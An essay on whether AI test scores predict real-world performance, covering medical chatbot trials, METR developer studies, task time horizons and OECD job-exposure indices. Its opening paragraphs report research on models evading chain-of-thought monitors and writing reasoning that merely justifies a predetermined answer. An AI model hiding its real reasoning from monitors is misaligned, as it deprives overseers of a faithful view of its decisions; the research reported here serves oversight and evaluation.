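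A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on tasks hard enough to require written intermediate steps. On easier tasks, the text can be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

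In the 2026 results from Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra at its low effort setting answered 94.9 per cent of prompts correctly on one try, using an average of 14 reasoning tokens per prompt. Fourteen tokens are too few to describe how it counted mugs or traced a path through a picture, though the visible answer may add a step or two. Weaker models sometimes derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which happened in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures.

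Providers also often hide a model's reasoning. ARC Prize's adapted setup passes Astra's earlier reasoning back to the model in a form that the testers can't read, so the highest-scoring run is the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

Evaluators who can see and edit a model's reasoning can experiment on it as they do on test items. For example, they can change a number in one step and let the model continue from there. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. If it doesn't, either the model corrected the error, which careful readers can usually see in the text that follows, or the answer never depended on the step.

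## Whether test scores predict results in real use

Altered questions and unfamiliar games are still tests, with rules and answers that the experimenters control. To establish predictive validity, evaluators need an outcome from outside the test, such as whether patients get the right treatment or a company ships working software. Psychologists can test job applicants and look up their performance years later, but AI developers usually replace a model before evaluators have years of results. Users also learn to write better requests, and companies add new tools, so results can improve even if the model stays the same.

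Correlating test scores with outcomes also requires many models doing the same work. With only three models, the ranking by outcomes would match the ranking by test scores one time in six by chance. Most researchers therefore compare people who have AI with people who don't. This shows whether AI helps, but gives only indirect evidence of whether a test would have predicted that.

### Medical advice with and without users

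Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions, in a randomised trial that Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises. They used ten everyday scenarios and 1,298 participants in the UK. Participants had to identify a condition, such as gallstones, and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used its usual resources, such as search engines. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

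| | Relevant condition identified | Correct action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

Without users, the models missed the condition in only 5.1 per cent of cases, so nearly all the failures to identify it arose when people and models had to work together. If a model succeeds 94.9 per cent of the time when it gets all the facts and the user accepts its answer, and never otherwise, a success rate of 34.5 per cent would mean that both happened in only about 36 per cent of cases. The models often chose the wrong action even without users, failing in 43.7 per cent of cases when given the full scenario. Adding users raised that failure rate by about 12 percentage points.

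In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed. A good doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them, so missing information isn't only the user's fault. A test that gives the model the whole scenario doesn't measure whether it would ask for missing details.

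The trial shows that a model's knowledge of the right diagnosis is a poor basis for forecasting its performance as a medical assistant when its communication is untested. It does not refute Wang and colleagues' claim that communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving together predict that performance, because nobody had measured the three abilities separately in these models and made a forecast from them. Bean and Payne's team also concluded that simulated interactions fail to predict the difficulties that real users cause. Evaluators who measured communication with simulated patients might therefore still have made the wrong forecast, so confidence in such a forecast is hard to defend without a trial on real users.

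The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) provides more recent evidence, comparing 12 language models with eight experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, scored on average 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts on five objective measures of clinical competence. In subjective ratings, the best models outscored the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but scored lower on professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). The interviewing result fits the trial, where much of the difficulty was in getting the facts from the patient.

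### Developers working on their own projects

Software has better outcome data than medicine because developers keep detailed records of their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

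Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as a check on ability tests.

The result applies to those tools and those developers. A model can write good code and still slow down someone who already knows the project well, because explaining the task and checking the code also take time. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description of the task doesn't measure the time spent on either.

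METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that ten returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

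The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that the trial required to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Selection of this kind can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI reduces the time a developer needs by 50 per cent on 30 per cent of tasks and by 5 per cent on the rest. The average saving is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5, or 18.5 per cent. If the developer withholds the first group of tasks, the trial will show a saving of only 5 per cent. METR therefore thinks its raw figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded hours for each task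 are hard to interpret.

Asking developers directly avoids the selection problem but again relies on their unreliable impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI currently makes their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and makes them 3 times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

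The benefit also varies with the user. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti, Neffke and colleagues in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent. Only the experienced programmers became more productive. A score from testing the model alone cannot predict this difference between users.

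### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds, as a multiple of the level without them. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of the project.

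| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, this gives

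output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and output both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8, output rises only to 1.24, and no amount of code would raise it above 1.26. On this account, a test could measure coding ability perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how much software a company will release.

But the researchers can't rule out that some of the extra code is poor. They also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in three and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users have not found them yet. If quality is the problem, an ability test that only checks whether code runs leaves out something important.

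Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on coding activity rose around the time of major model launches. This favours capability measures because it suggests that better models lead to more code, although developers may also have changed their habits when a new model came out. The study covers public projects, so the effects may differ for software that companies write for internal use. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the figures may not apply outside software.

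### The length of task a system can complete

One widely used measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, does not name an ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that typically take people two hours, however long the system itself takes.

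METR has several software engineers attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. The horizon comes from fitting this curve to each system's results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the system's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, in minutes, α is higher for stronger systems, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, P is one half, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α / β. With α = 5.6 and β = 0.7, for example, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same system would succeed on about 80 per cent of tasks that take people 64 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take 17 hours. Someone who needs dependable results should therefore use a much shorter figure than the 50 per cent horizon.

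GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

METR published its newest results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

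The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models failed few of the tasks it then had, which makes it hard to tell strong systems apart. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete these, and METR has often had to use expert estimates instead.

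*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much these human times matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, turning a 40-hour horizon into 92 or 17 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

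### Whether the horizon measures an ability after all

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. They compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with the time it takes humans. Longer tasks were clearly harder across the whole set, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

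They also estimated each system's ability with an item response model. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR does not present its measure as a latent ability, but in practice it seems to behave like an estimate of one, expressed in units readers can understand. If so, a forecast for a new kind of task needs the same evidence as any other claim about ability.

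Another of their results affects what "half the time" means. If every run were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A system with a four-hour horizon can therefore often do one four-hour task every time and never do another. Borsboom and colleagues had raised the same ambiguity about John's 0.70 chance of a correct answer. A user cannot tell from human time alone which kind of task they have.

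Outside software, the time a task takes people has often been a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One reason, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), is that some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI quickly does other tasks that would take people a very long time. Human time is in effect a single rating of a task's demands. ADeLe's 18 scales provide more information, but even forecasts based on them were weaker on unseen benchmarks.

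The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to what the Delphi panel meant by evaluation, one of the central skills of critical thinking. A system that can finish a week of software work may therefore still be worse than a person at judging an argument.

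One explanation is that developers can train models on software tasks by rewarding solutions that pass an automatic check, while research ideas are much harder to check this way. If so, success on long tasks that can be checked automatically is evidence about other such tasks, but much weaker evidence about work whose quality a person has to judge.

### From ability scales to occupations

The OECD has used its AI Capability Indicators to compare AI with the demands of whole occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* introduces an "AI Capability Gap", the distance between the levels an occupation requires on the nine scales and the levels AI has reached. A smaller gap means greater exposure to AI. The scales for problem solving and for metacognition and critical thinking both contribute to the gap.

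An earlier OECD chapter, *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, describes the planned procedure, in which job experts rate the levels that a sample of occupations and tasks require, and AI-based techniques and statistics extend those judgements to the rest. For example, the OECD places adapting teaching methods to students' needs at level 4 for problem solving because the teacher has to notice why a student doesn't understand. The OECD calls these early judgements tentative and in need of validation.

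Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives results for groups among roughly 900 occupations:

| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gap for billing clerks and data entry workers is at or near zero. Taken literally, a gap of zero means that AI has every ability the job requires at the required level. But the scales do not measure whether the software can open a company's old accounting system, or whether anyone has written down how the company handles disputed bills. Adding up the shortfalls also gives the same total to a job that requires two more levels of physical manipulation than AI has and a job that requires two more levels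 of critical thinking, although progress in language models might close only the second gap.

The index is also sensitive to the AI ratings. If AI's cognitive abilities rise by one level, exposure spreads to computing, business, finance and parts of management. Experts who disagree by one level about current systems would therefore disagree about whether a large part of the labour market is exposed.

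The OECD's summary of its index comparing AI and job capabilities mentions no check against outcomes. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD stresses that the index does not predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and organisations' choices. That caution is justified, but it leaves unclear what result would show that the index is wrong.

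Employment growth would be a poor test of whether the experts judged AI's abilities correctly, because AI can either reduce the need for workers or lower the price of their services enough to increase demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* applied an older measure of exposure to AI, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, to 23 OECD countries and found no clear overall relationship with employment growth. In occupations with heavy computer use, however, greater exposure was associated with faster growth.

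Researchers could test the index more directly by sampling tasks from occupations with small, medium and large gaps and giving them to AI systems, along with the information a worker would have. Experienced workers would then mark the results without knowing who produced them. If the index is sound, the systems should succeed less often as the gap grows.

### Finding out why a system failed

A poor result in real use counts against an ability measure only if the system had the information and the opportunity to use the ability. Evaluators can investigate this by changing one part of the situation at a time:

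| Change | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Give the model the full medical case instead of the user's account | The model lacked information |
| Let the same users describe their case to a doctor by text | A better interviewer could have obtained the information |
| Add a project's unwritten rules to the instructions | The model lacked context that the developers had |
| Give a software team more reviewers | The organisation could not absorb the extra code |

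If a doctor gets the facts from the same users and the model doesn't, the model lacks an ability the test didn't measure. If the doctor fails too, the problem is more with the users or the text format. The medical trial tested the model with these users but not a doctor, so it can't separate these explanations.

When none of the changes helps, the most likely cause is a weakness in the ability itself. The closest example is choosing a medical action, which the models often got wrong even with the full scenario. A high score on a medical licensing exam would have overstated how well they could make that decision.

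The evaluations that METR's staff rejected are harder to explain. The models may have lacked the judgement to design good evaluations, or information about which ones METR already had and what its researchers needed. METR could show the models some rejected designs with the staff's reasons and ask for new ones. If the new designs were useful, missing context would explain much of the failure, and a better briefing might solve the problem without a more capable model.
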